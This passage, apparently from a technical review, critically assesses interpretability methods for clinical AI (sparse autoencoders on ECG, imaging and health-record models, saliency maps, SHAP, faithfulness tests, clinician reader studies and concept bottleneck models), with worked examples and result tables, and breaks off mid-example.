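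Fine-tuning raised the PathoROB index most for Phikon-v2, from 0.47 to 0.81. Filiot and colleagues clustered its representations of Camelyon tiles without using labels. Before fine-tuning, the clusters partly matched the hospitals the tiles came from and were unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards the reverse was true, although the fine-tuning had not used images from any of the five hospitals. A probe might still identify the hospital from the new representations, since information can remain readable without determining the main clusters.

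A more direct test used 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines. It measured whether the encoder placed each tile closer to the same piece of tissue from the other scanners than to any other tile. For H-optimus-0, the mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, increased from 0.91 to about 0.99. Because the tissue was identical, differences between patients could not affect the result.

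The evidence that fine-tuning prevents clinical errors is weaker. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the PathoROB index does not directly measure how much performance on a particular task, such as predicting a biomarker, changes with the scanner or stain. The index also excluded more than half of the Camelyon tiles for every encoder that Grisi and colleagues tested, so an improved score may not extend to the tiles where the hospital's influence is strongest.

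## Taking a representation apart into readable features

A probe needs a label for every patient, so it cannot reveal a cue that nobody recorded. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained without labels, that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The evaluator then examines what each feature responds to.

Researchers developed SAEs for language models. They suspected that a network can represent more concepts than its representation has numbers, by giving each concept a direction that involves many numbers. Each number would then take part in many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one by one would reveal little. An SAE is an attempt to recover these directions.

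### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let h be the list of numbers in one representation. A TopK SAE, a widely used type, processes it in three steps:

1. Encode: compute an activation for every feature in the dictionary, a = W_enc h + b_enc.
2. Select: keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero, which gives z.
3. Decode: rebuild the representation from the active features, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

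Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original representation and the rebuilt one. The dictionary usually has more features than h has numbers, so a network that could use all of them might just copy h. The limit k forces the network to learn directions that can describe many patients using only a few features for each.

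Suppose h has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction, and k is 1, so the SAE keeps only the largest activation. For h = (3, 4), the activations are 3, 4 and 5. The SAE keeps the third feature and decodes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which equals h. For h = (3, 4.5), the third activation is again the largest, at 5.4. The SAE decodes (3.24, 4.32), so the loss is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09. If the images that most strongly activate the third feature all came from a portable scanner, the evaluator would label it "portable scanner".

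Real dictionaries are much larger. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) rewrites lists of 384 numbers using 3,072 features, 16 of them active at a time. BatchTopK, a common variant, applies the limit across a whole batch of patients, so a complicated case can use more features than a simple one.

An SAE always produces features, whether or not they mean anything, so an evaluator should check them in this order:

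1. Measure how much of the representation the SAE reconstructs.
2. Count the dead features, which never activate.
3. Test whether single features match clinical measurements in patients held out from training.
4. Retrain with other random seeds and see which features come back.
5. Compare the results with those of random dictionaries or untrained networks.
6. Change a feature and see whether the model's output changes as its label predicts.

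### Reconstruction and dead features

The usual score for reconstruction is explained variance, or R². It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average representation.

ECG-InterpBench applies this check to six ECG foundation models. Duan froze the models and trained 450 SAEs across five depths per model, five dictionary sizes and three seeds. The recordings came from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs. The SAEs reconstructed HuBERT-ECG's representations best, with an average R² of 0.985, and ST-MEM's worst, at 0.916.

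Larger dictionaries did not help. As the number of features rose from 768 to 24,576, with about 96 active per ECG throughout, the average R² slipped from 0.968 to 0.948 and the share of dead features rose from 2% to 60%. HuBERT-ECG had the best reconstruction and also the most dead features, 34% on average. (A rare finding can make a feature look dead. If one patient in 10,000 had a condition, a feature that detected it perfectly would probably stay silent on all 3,325 of the benchmark's validation ECGs.)

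Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial representations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them. When some directions were much more common than others, all four reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most frequent. This suggests that an SAE could reconstruct a clinical model's representations well and still have no feature for an uncommon disease.

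### Matching features to clinical measurements

ECGs suit the third check because PTB-XL supplies 49 measurements and waveform descriptions for each recording, such as heart rate and the duration of the QRS complex, the spike that accompanies each heartbeat. For each measurement, Duan chose the feature that correlated with it most strongly on 4,096 training ECGs, then computed its correlation in 2,862 other patients. Choosing and scoring a feature on the same patients would inflate the correlation. For example, with 100 patients and 6,144 features of pure noise, the best feature would correlate with a measurement at about 0.4.

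ECG-JEPA came first on this check, with an average correlation of 0.351 across dictionary sizes, and HuBERT-ECG came fifth. The same two models led on reconstruction and single-feature match when Duan repeated the work on 100,000 ECGs from another collection, which had only seven measurements available.

The comparison with simpler methods is less flattering to SAEs. The table gives average correlations on held-out patients for dictionaries of 6,144 features:

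| Model | All 768 numbers combined | Best single number | Best SAE feature | Best random feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.764 | 0.377 | 0.320 | 0.232 |
| CSFM | 0.651 | 0.301 | 0.266 | 0.190 |
| ECG-FM | 0.766 | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.243 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.726 | 0.421 | 0.342 | 0.290 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.665 | 0.325 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| ST-MEM | 0.725 | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.245 |

The random features came from dictionaries of random directions and went through the same selection step and the same choice of the best feature on training data. Trained features beat them by only 0.034 to 0.088. In ECG-JEPA, random directions achieved 85% of the trained features' score. In all six models, the best single number in the original representation matched the measurements better than the best SAE feature, even though there were only 768 numbers to choose from.

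The correlations may be low partly because the features are usually zero, which limits how closely they can track a continuous measurement. If QRS durations followed a bell curve, a feature that flagged exactly the longest 5% would have a correlation of only 0.47 with duration, although a cardiologist would find it easy to read. Sparsity cannot explain why the trained features did only slightly better than random directions, which were just as sparse. For these measurements, training the dictionary added little beyond what a large random one provides.

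### When a language model names the features

Most medical images come without a list of measurements, so researchers have used language models to name the features and check the names. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on representations of 909,873 CT and MRI slices, produced by BiomedParse, a biomedical model, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one. From each model, they took the 100 features that responded most consistently to the same organs. MedGemma wrote a description of each feature based on five images that strongly activated it and details such as the scan type and the patient's age. A separate run of MedGemma received the same images and had to pick the right description from five, four of which belonged to other features.

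It ranked the right description first for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features, where guessing would give 20. The descriptions therefore fit the images they were based on better than descriptions of other features did, but they may not fit new images. The other descriptions could also be easy to rule out, since a description of a head MRI is plainly wrong for abdominal CT slices. No clinician rated the concepts. The dataset also excludes pathological cases, so the features mostly concern anatomy and imaging technique.

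*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre et al., 2025) set a harder task for chest X-rays. After naming a feature, MedGemma had to sort images into those that activated it and those that did not, with equal numbers of each. Its accuracy exceeded 70% for 21 distinct SAE features, but for only two of the numbers in the original representation. Comparing these counts favours the SAE because it had 8,192 features against 512 numbers, although 30% of the features were dead. However, a larger share of the SAE's results were also high accuracies, and accuracy dropped when the researchers shuffled the names among the features.

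Even at 70%, the sorting is wrong for three images in ten. The names are also less specific than a clinician would want. One describes a collapsed lung together with "multiple lines/tubes in place", and another a cardiac device together with fluid in the lungs. These features combine a disease with its treatment, and that mixture lets a model detect a collapsed lung by its chest drain.

### A health-record model and a misleading AUROC

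Sainsbury and colleagues studied FlatASCEND, a small model that reads a patient's record as a sequence of coded events, such as a high troponin result or a dose of warfarin. At the model's input, 46% of SAE features responded to a single type of event. By the sixth layer only 0.5% did, and the average feature responded to about 30 types, up from three. One of the later features responded mainly to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, but also to a raised white cell count and electrolyte replacement. Another responded to three classes of drug used to sedate patients on ventilators.

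The researchers interpret this as a progression from individual events to clinical concepts. But they did not repeat the analysis on an untrained model. Any transformer mixes in more information from neighbouring events with each layer, so some of the broadening might occur without any clinical learning.

They also tested whether the features could predict death in hospital. For each patient they averaged the SAE features over the record and fitted a logistic regression, then did the same with the original, or dense, representation. A third model used only counts of each type of event:

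| Data | Period used | SAE features | Dense representation | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU-CRD | Whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU-CRD | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |

With the whole stay available, the SAE features had the highest AUROC in both intensive-care datasets. But the last part of a stay can include orders for comfort care or the withdrawal of treatment, which reveal the outcome. The advantage disappeared when the researchers used only the first 48 hours of the record, and on MIMIC-IV the SAE features did worse than counting events. An evaluator who compared the methods only on whole stays would have wrongly concluded that readable features improve prediction, because with the 48-hour limit they lowered AUROC by 0.078.

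The sparse features may have benefited most from the leak because they keep strong, discrete signals, such as a single revealing order, and discard weak ones. Results on INSPECT, a set of outpatient records, are consistent with this: the dense representation explained 67% of the variation in length of stay, and the SAE features explained 13%. A continuous quantity depends on many small contributions, which the top-k step removes. Losing them would also lower correlations with ECG measurements.

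### Features with a time and a place in the record

Clinicians think in episodes, such as a night of falling blood pressure, but a standard SAE feature has no duration. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) add duration by giving each feature in the dictionary up to four bell-shaped time windows. Each feature also has a short list of the clinical variables it may use. The researchers train the dictionary on 48-hour intensive care records, then train a separate selector to find the features that matter for each prediction.

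Yeo and colleagues tested the selection by replacing each event it marked as most important with the nearest other value of the same variable and measuring how far the prediction moved. On four of five models, the prediction moved by 0.043 to 0.097 on average, more than with any competing method; the best competitor moved it by 0.037 to 0.063. On the fifth model, STraTS, it moved by 0.016, against 0.071 for the best competitor. They attribute this failure to STraTS blending variables before the dictionary can separate them.

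Four clinicians rated 30 feature labels for plausibility and gave average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. These ratings are better evidence than a language model's judgment, but some of the plausibility comes from the design of the SAE, because its training loss rewards features whose variables belong to one organ system. When the researchers removed the time windows and the grouping by organ system, the measure of how well each feature kept to one system fell from 92% to 37%, with little effect on how well the features accounted for predictions. The features' focus on single organ systems therefore reflects the SAE's design more than the clinical model.

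The labels also accounted for much of the features' advantage in written explanations. One language model wrote explanations from either the selected features or a list of important measurements identified by integrated gradients, a standard attribution method. A second language model compared the two versions on their use of clinical concepts and chose the feature-based text in 33 of 50 cases and the other in 15. Without the labels, the feature-based text no longer had a clear advantage.

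### If features change with the seed, what has been discovered?

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs with three seeds and paired the features whose directions were most similar. In the sixth layer, only 21% of features had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in every comparison. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had found 30% for a much larger SAE on the language model Llama 3 8B.

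This is a serious objection to the whole approach. If retraining the SAE would replace four out of five features, the troponin feature may reflect one training run rather than the clinical model. Sainsbury and colleagues accept this objection and present their individual features only as illustrations.

Two SAE training runs can learn different features that span the same subspace of the representation. For example, suppose one SAE learns three directions in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every direction in the first set is 60° from its nearest neighbour in the second, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature counts as reproduced. Both SAEs can still rebuild any point in the plane from two active features, so the plane itself is reproducible.

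Duan's results are consistent with this. In the repeat on 100,000 ECGs, matched features from different runs had average cosine similarities of only 0.29 to 0.38, but the subspaces spanned by the most active features overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78. Two random sets of 256 directions in a 768-dimensional space would already overlap by about a third by chance.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough case for the reply. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an early language model, changing only the SAEs' starting weights. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features mattered little individually, since deleting them harmed reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features' directions also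 lay in a smaller subspace, which was nearly the same from run to run.

Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to show that this geometry is enough to cause instability. They created 100 known features and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

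The reply is weaker for clinical models. In GPT-2, unstable features were mostly rare and responded to superficial patterns such as punctuation and fragments of words. A language researcher can ignore these with little harm, but a rare and superficial pattern, such as a mark that one scanner leaves on its images, may be what a clinical evaluator is looking for. An evaluator also cannot name a stable subspace with hundreds of dimensions or show it to a doctor. Such a subspace is evidence that the SAE has found real structure in the representation, but not that any one feature is a concept the model uses. Paulo and Belrose similarly call the features a pragmatically useful decomposition rather than a complete list of what the model truly uses.

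Some methods produce more stable dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize new SAEs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed almost as well as before. In the clinical time-series method, matched features from independent runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 and shared 77% of their variables, perhaps because the fixed structure leaves fewer ways to describe the same pattern. Evaluators who plan to report individual features should train with several seeds and report only the features that recur, along with the share that did not recur.

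### Random controls

The random dictionaries in ECG-InterpBench test whether training the SAE achieved anything, while an untrained encoder tests whether the structure comes from what the clinical model learned. When Wesp and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of BiomedParse with random weights, some reconstructed its representations well, with an R² of up to 0.915. But the features were poor at recognising anatomy, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.65, compared with about 0.82 for the best SAE on the trained model. The trained model's features therefore carry information that the model learned.

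Comparison with an untrained model is most important when features score high for readability. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could get high marks from an automatic judge of feature descriptions, although few of the features were stable across seeds. Wesp and colleagues left the untrained encoder out of their description test, so it is unclear how many of the 70 or 83 correct choices that encoder would have matched.

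Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead. They fixed its encoder or its feature directions at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. On language models, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 for readability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to what the model recalls. Limiting how far the directions move still allows substantial learning, since a direction at the minimum permitted cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a learned part three quarters as large as its random part. Even so, a high readability score alone is not evidence that an SAE found the concepts its model uses.

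### Changing a feature to see what it does

A feature can match a clinical concept without affecting any prediction, just as a probe can recover information that the classifier doesn't use. To test whether a feature affects predictions, the evaluator has to intervene by turning it down or off inside the model, running the rest of the computation and comparing the output with the original.

Sainsbury and colleagues tried this with warfarin, a drug that slows clotting and so raises a blood measurement called the INR. FlatASCEND can generate a patient's future events, so the researchers could compare simulated INR results with and without the drug. They then switched off, or in one case strongly turned down, the features that responded to high INR values. If these features carried the link, the simulated effect of warfarin should shrink, giving a negative change:

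| Intervention | Change from INR features | Average change from random features | Range for random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, difference only | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, difference only | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, features turned down | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

The first row replaces the model's representation with the SAE's reconstruction, which introduces errors everywhere. The other rows avoid this by adding only the difference that the edit makes:

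new h = h + W_dec (edited z − original z)

This correction reduced the background noise about 86-fold. But the INR features didn't have an effect clearly outside the range for random features in any of the four experiments, so the result is inconclusive. Each experiment used only 10 to 20 random sets, and with 10, even an effect larger than all of them would have a p-value of about 0.09. The edits were also crude. An earlier analysis had put the warfarin effect itself at 0.052, so turning down random features in layer 9 was, on average, enough to cancel it.

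Duan obtained a clearer result with ECG models. Duan changed either five SAE features or five of the original numbers until a fixed readout of one measurement, such as heart rate, had moved by the same amount in both cases, then recorded how far the readouts of unrelated measurements moved. In the five models that could be tested, the unrelated readouts moved 0.69 to 1.14 times as far as the intended one with SAE features, and 1.32 to 2.13 times as far with the original numbers. Changing SAE features was therefore more selective, even though they match the measurements less well. The side effects were still large, only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements qualified in each model, and the experiment tested readouts of measurements, not diagnoses.

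### Suppressing scanner features in tissue slides

If an SAE separates the signature of a scanner from the signs of disease, a team could remove the signature without retraining the encoder. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tested this on prostate tissue from a single Hamburg dataset. The differences they tried to remove came from scanners and tissue preparation, so the study says nothing direct about new hospitals. They proceeded in four steps:

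1. Train an SAE with 3,840 features on images of the same tissue from two scanning set-ups, A and B.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell A from B, and rank the features by how strongly they point to B.
3. Set the highest-ranked features to zero.
4. Train a second classifier, on images from A only, to predict whether the cancer returned within five years.

They tested the second classifier on new patients from both set-ups and on four other versions of the data with different preparation or scanning:

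| Input to the classifier | AUROC, set-ups A and B | AUROC, four unseen versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All SAE features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 features removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 features removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gain on the unseen versions was less than 0.01, and it appeared only after the researchers removed 91% of the features. On one of the four versions, AUROC fell from 0.605 to 0.586. A team with data only from A and B would have removed 256 features, because that worked best on A and B, and would have scored slightly lower on the unseen versions than with the original representation.

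The study also does not report AUROC after removing 3,500 random features, which is the most important control for this table. Witte and colleagues compared their choice of features with random removal only on an index of how strongly the scanner shapes the representation, where targeted removal worked better. A classifier with 340 inputs has less opportunity to overfit than one with 3,840, so some or all of the small gain could come from having fewer inputs.

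### An attention head that responds to text on X-rays

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without SAEs, by examining a vision transformer's attention heads. These components determine how much each image patch contributes when the network updates its internal numbers. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 heads of a transformer pretrained on everyday photographs. On one chest X-ray, a single head in the eighth layer placed 35% of its attention on a corner patch containing printed text. In 123 of 200 X-rays, that head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre.

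To test whether the text was responsible, the researchers painted over the corner with a texture resembling the surrounding image. In the 123 affected X-rays, the head's attention to the lungs rose 1.52-fold on average, while in the other 77 it barely changed. Similar heads appeared in two other transformers. Fine-tuning the first model on X-rays did not remove the behaviour, though the researchers used only 200 images.

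They then switched the head off in a version of the transformer trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images with the supposed shortcut and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Removing the heads therefore didn't affect the images with the supposed shortcut more than the others.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same signal, so the shortcut survives the removal and output tests cannot detect it. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the classifier does not use the text for its diagnoses. The two additional heads do not show which explanation is correct, because the researchers selected them for their narrowly focused attention and did not show that they respond to text. A more direct test would have been to paint over the corner and check whether the diagnosis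 changed, but the researchers measured only where the head's attention went.

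## Testing explanations of individual predictions

Probes and sparse features describe what a representation holds across many patients. A doctor looking at one patient's result is more likely to see a heatmap over the image, or a list of the measurements that raised the risk. Such explanations need three separate tests:

- Faithfulness: whether the explanation reflects the computation behind the prediction.
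- Agreement with clinical knowledge: whether it highlights what a clinician would consider relevant.
- Usefulness: whether people make better decisions with it than without it.

Tests of faithfulness and plausibility can give conflicting results. If a model relies on which scanner produced the image, a faithful explanation will highlight traces of the scanner, and clinicians will rightly find it implausible.

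### What the explanations claim to show

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and 20 of them used a method called Grad-CAM. It works on a late layer of the network, a coarse grid in which each position holds many channels that respond to different patterns:

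1. Measure how strongly the score for a finding, such as pneumonia, depends on each channel.
2. Multiply each channel by that weight and add up the channels at every grid position.
3. Set negative sums to zero and stretch the grid over the image.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) points out that in a common type of network, the sums from step 2 add up to the finding's score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map is therefore the score spread over the image. It can show where the evidence lies, but it is not an independent check on the prediction.

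SHAP assigns each input a share of the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. It builds on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. If the inputs are revealed to the model one at a time, an input's SHAP value is the change in the prediction when that input is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

Concept-based explanations use named clinical findings instead of pixels or raw measurements. The TCAV method estimates how much a user-defined concept influences a model's predictions. Concept bottleneck models compute each prediction from concept scores.

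Explaining an output is a narrower task than auditing a representation, as Duan notes, which is why SAE features need tests of their own.

### A SHAP calculation with two inputs

Take model A from hospital 1, and suppose that it receives the lung sign and the scanner as two columns in a table. It predicts a risk of 0.8 if the sign is present and 0.2 otherwise, and ignores the scanner. The average prediction is 0.5. For a patient with the sign and a portable X-ray, SHAP has to divide the remaining 0.3 between the two inputs. With v for the average prediction when the model knows only certain inputs:

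SHAP(sign) = ½ [v(sign) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(scanner)]

To compute v(scanner), the software must fill in the unknown lung sign. It can draw the sign from all patients, half of whom have it, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. Or it can draw only from patients X-rayed with the portable scanner, 68% of whom have the sign, which gives 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.61.

| | Unknown input drawn from all patients | Unknown input drawn from similar patients |
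|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| v(sign) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| v(scanner) | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| v(both) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SHAP value of the sign | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| SHAP value of the scanner | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Both versions add up to 0.3, but the one on the right gives the scanner credit even though the model does not use it. The scanner helps to predict the lung sign, so it receives part of the sign's credit, and the model wrongly appears to rely on a shortcut. The version on the left avoids this, but it can feed the model combinations of inputs that no real patient has, and the model's behaviour on these may be arbitrary. An evaluator looking for shortcuts should generally prefer the version on the left, and should always check which one the software uses.

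### Testing faithfulness

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed replacing a model's trained weights with random ones and recomputing the explanation. If the explanation barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM among the methods found to be insensitive to the weights.

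However, the result can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Passing also doesn't show that a map is useful. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised the last layer of two chest X-ray models, the new Grad-CAM maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 and −0.13), so both models passed. Yet their maps later proved nearly useless for spotting errors.

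A deletion test is a stricter check of an explanation. The evaluator removes the parts of the image that the explanation ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. The score is the area under the confidence curve, and a lower area means a more faithful explanation. The evaluator compares this score with the one obtained by removing parts in random order.

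Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, showed how much the result depends on what replaces the missing parts. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and tested seven explanation methods on 116 scans. The results for Grad-CAM were:

| Replacement for the removed parts | Random order | Grad-CAM order |
|---|---|---|
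| Black, darker than any real scan | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| White, brighter than any real scan | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| The scan's own darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| None: the transformer skips the part | 0.512 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM looks hardly better than chance when black patches cover the removed parts of the image, probably because such unnatural images disrupt the model wherever the patches fall. It is clearly better than chance when the transformer skips the removed parts instead. An evaluator who used only black patches would have wrongly rejected Grad-CAM. The classifier was weak, with an accuracy of 57%, so the ranking of the seven methods may not hold for better models.

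Heatmaps from language models that read X-rays have done worse. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered 256 squares of each X-ray one at a time and measured how much MedGemma's answer changed. These changes had a correlation of −0.10 with the model's attention heatmap on 474 X-rays and 0.06 on a second dataset, so the heatmap contained almost no information about which squares affected the answer. Covering one small square may not change the answer if the finding is large, which would weaken the correlation even for a good heatmap. But none of six explanation methods, including integrated gradients, tracked the effects of covering squares.

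### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

A heatmap's agreement with radiologists is easiest to measure when they have outlined the finding. In the "pointing game", a heatmap counts as a hit if its peak falls inside the outline.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun and colleagues, 2020) compared eight saliency methods with networks trained specifically to locate a finding. For collapsed lungs, the maps' AUPRC ranged from 0.024 to 0.224, compared with 0.404 for the specialised network. For pneumonia, it ranged from 0.160 to 0.519, compared with 0.596. Saporta and colleagues reported in 2022 that saliency maps also located findings on chest X-rays less accurately than radiologists.

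Chapagai and colleagues still found a gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH, then tested both on 520 findings that radiologists had outlined on X-rays from Stanford. The peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. When radiologists marked a single point, it fell inside the outline for 88.8% of findings.

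Hit rates like these need a comparison with chance, because large findings in predictable places are easy to hit. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) compared a box around the hottest area of each map with boxes of the same size in other positions. Under a lenient overlap rule, a fixed box always counted as a hit for an enlarged heart. On one dataset, Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the best repositioned box for only two to four of seven findings. The comparison was not impossibly strict, since three radiologists beat that box for four to seven findings.

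Agreement can also vary between patient groups. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) studied 1,345 mammogram views with cancer and found that Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of lesions in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts. Much of the gap arose because specks of calcium, on which the maps scored poorly, were more common in dense breasts. Adjusting for lesion type and other differences reduced the gap from 14 to about 8 percentage points, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

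Jaheen also replaced the lesion with surrounding tissue and found that the classifiers' scores depended less on the lesion when the breast was dense. Some of the poor maps may therefore have correctly shown that a classifier was relying on other parts of the image.

A heatmap that highlights the region a radiologist expects can also be misleading. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) cites a brain tumour dataset in which a model can predict the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. A heatmap centred on the tumour would look right to a radiologist even if the model relied on those other parts.

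### Whether a plausible heatmap means a correct prediction

Hospitals often display heatmaps in the hope that staff will notice when the model looks in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea on 303,768 decisions per model from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They scored each heatmap by its enrichment, the share of heat that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. They then tested how well enrichment separated correct positive findings from false ones. For the convolutional network, the AUROCs were:

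| Score used to detect false positives | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap enrichment | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Model's own confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Adding enrichment to a confidence-based error detector fitted on NIH data did not improve it at any site and lowered its AUROC by 0.023 in Hanoi. Predictions whose heatmaps concentrated on the chest were wrong slightly more often at the NIH but right more often in Hanoi, so the pattern learned at the NIH did not hold in Hanoi.

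Enrichment is a crude measure because false alarms for pneumonia, like correct detections, usually come from something inside the chest. A radiologist who examined the exact spot might catch more errors, but the study had no human readers.

### Do explanations help clinicians?

The best-known experiment on readers is by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three of them from a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and it changed by the following number of percentage points:

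| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One of the biased models in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps made the fault visible by highlighting bones instead of lungs, yet clinicians who saw them did not do significantly better. The estimated benefit of the heatmaps was 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study does not rule out a moderate benefit, but even 7.2 points would not have made up for the harm from the biased models.

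Later experiments collected by Ud Din and colleagues give a similar picture:

- Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps as well. The last increase was not significant.
- Forty-five emergency physicians used a model with Grad-CAM heatmaps during live care and did not change their diagnoses.
- In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered diagnostic agreement.
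- In another study, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases that the researchers had chosen because its prediction was wrong.

The review's own totals look more favourable, with 23 of the 34 studies that measured effects on decisions counted as positive. But those 23 include the neurosurgeon study, where nearly all of the improvement came from the predictions rather than the explanations. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of them found a benefit, and both used explanations designed for that purpose, for example by presenting contrasting arguments. The median study had just ten clinicians.

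To isolate the effect of an explanation, a trial has to compare a prediction shown with its explanation to the same prediction shown alone. A trial can also use false explanations as a control. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of an insulin-dosing model in which researchers shuffled the contributions among the patient's features without telling the clinicians. If shuffled explanations increase clinicians' accuracy or confidence as much as real ones do, the increase does not come from the content of the explanations.

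### Concept bottleneck models and what slips through

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named findings, then predicts the outcome from those scores alone. A model for heart failure might score fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. A clinician can check each score, correct a wrong one and see how the prediction changes.

A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls this weakness concept leakage, which is different from the leakage of future information into a dataset. One proposed cause is that a short list of concepts cannot represent everything useful in the image, so the model learns to encode the extra information in the scores.

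Suppose a model in hospital 1 has a single concept, the lung sign, and gives it these scores:

| | Portable scanner | Other scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Sign absent | 0.3 | 0.1 |

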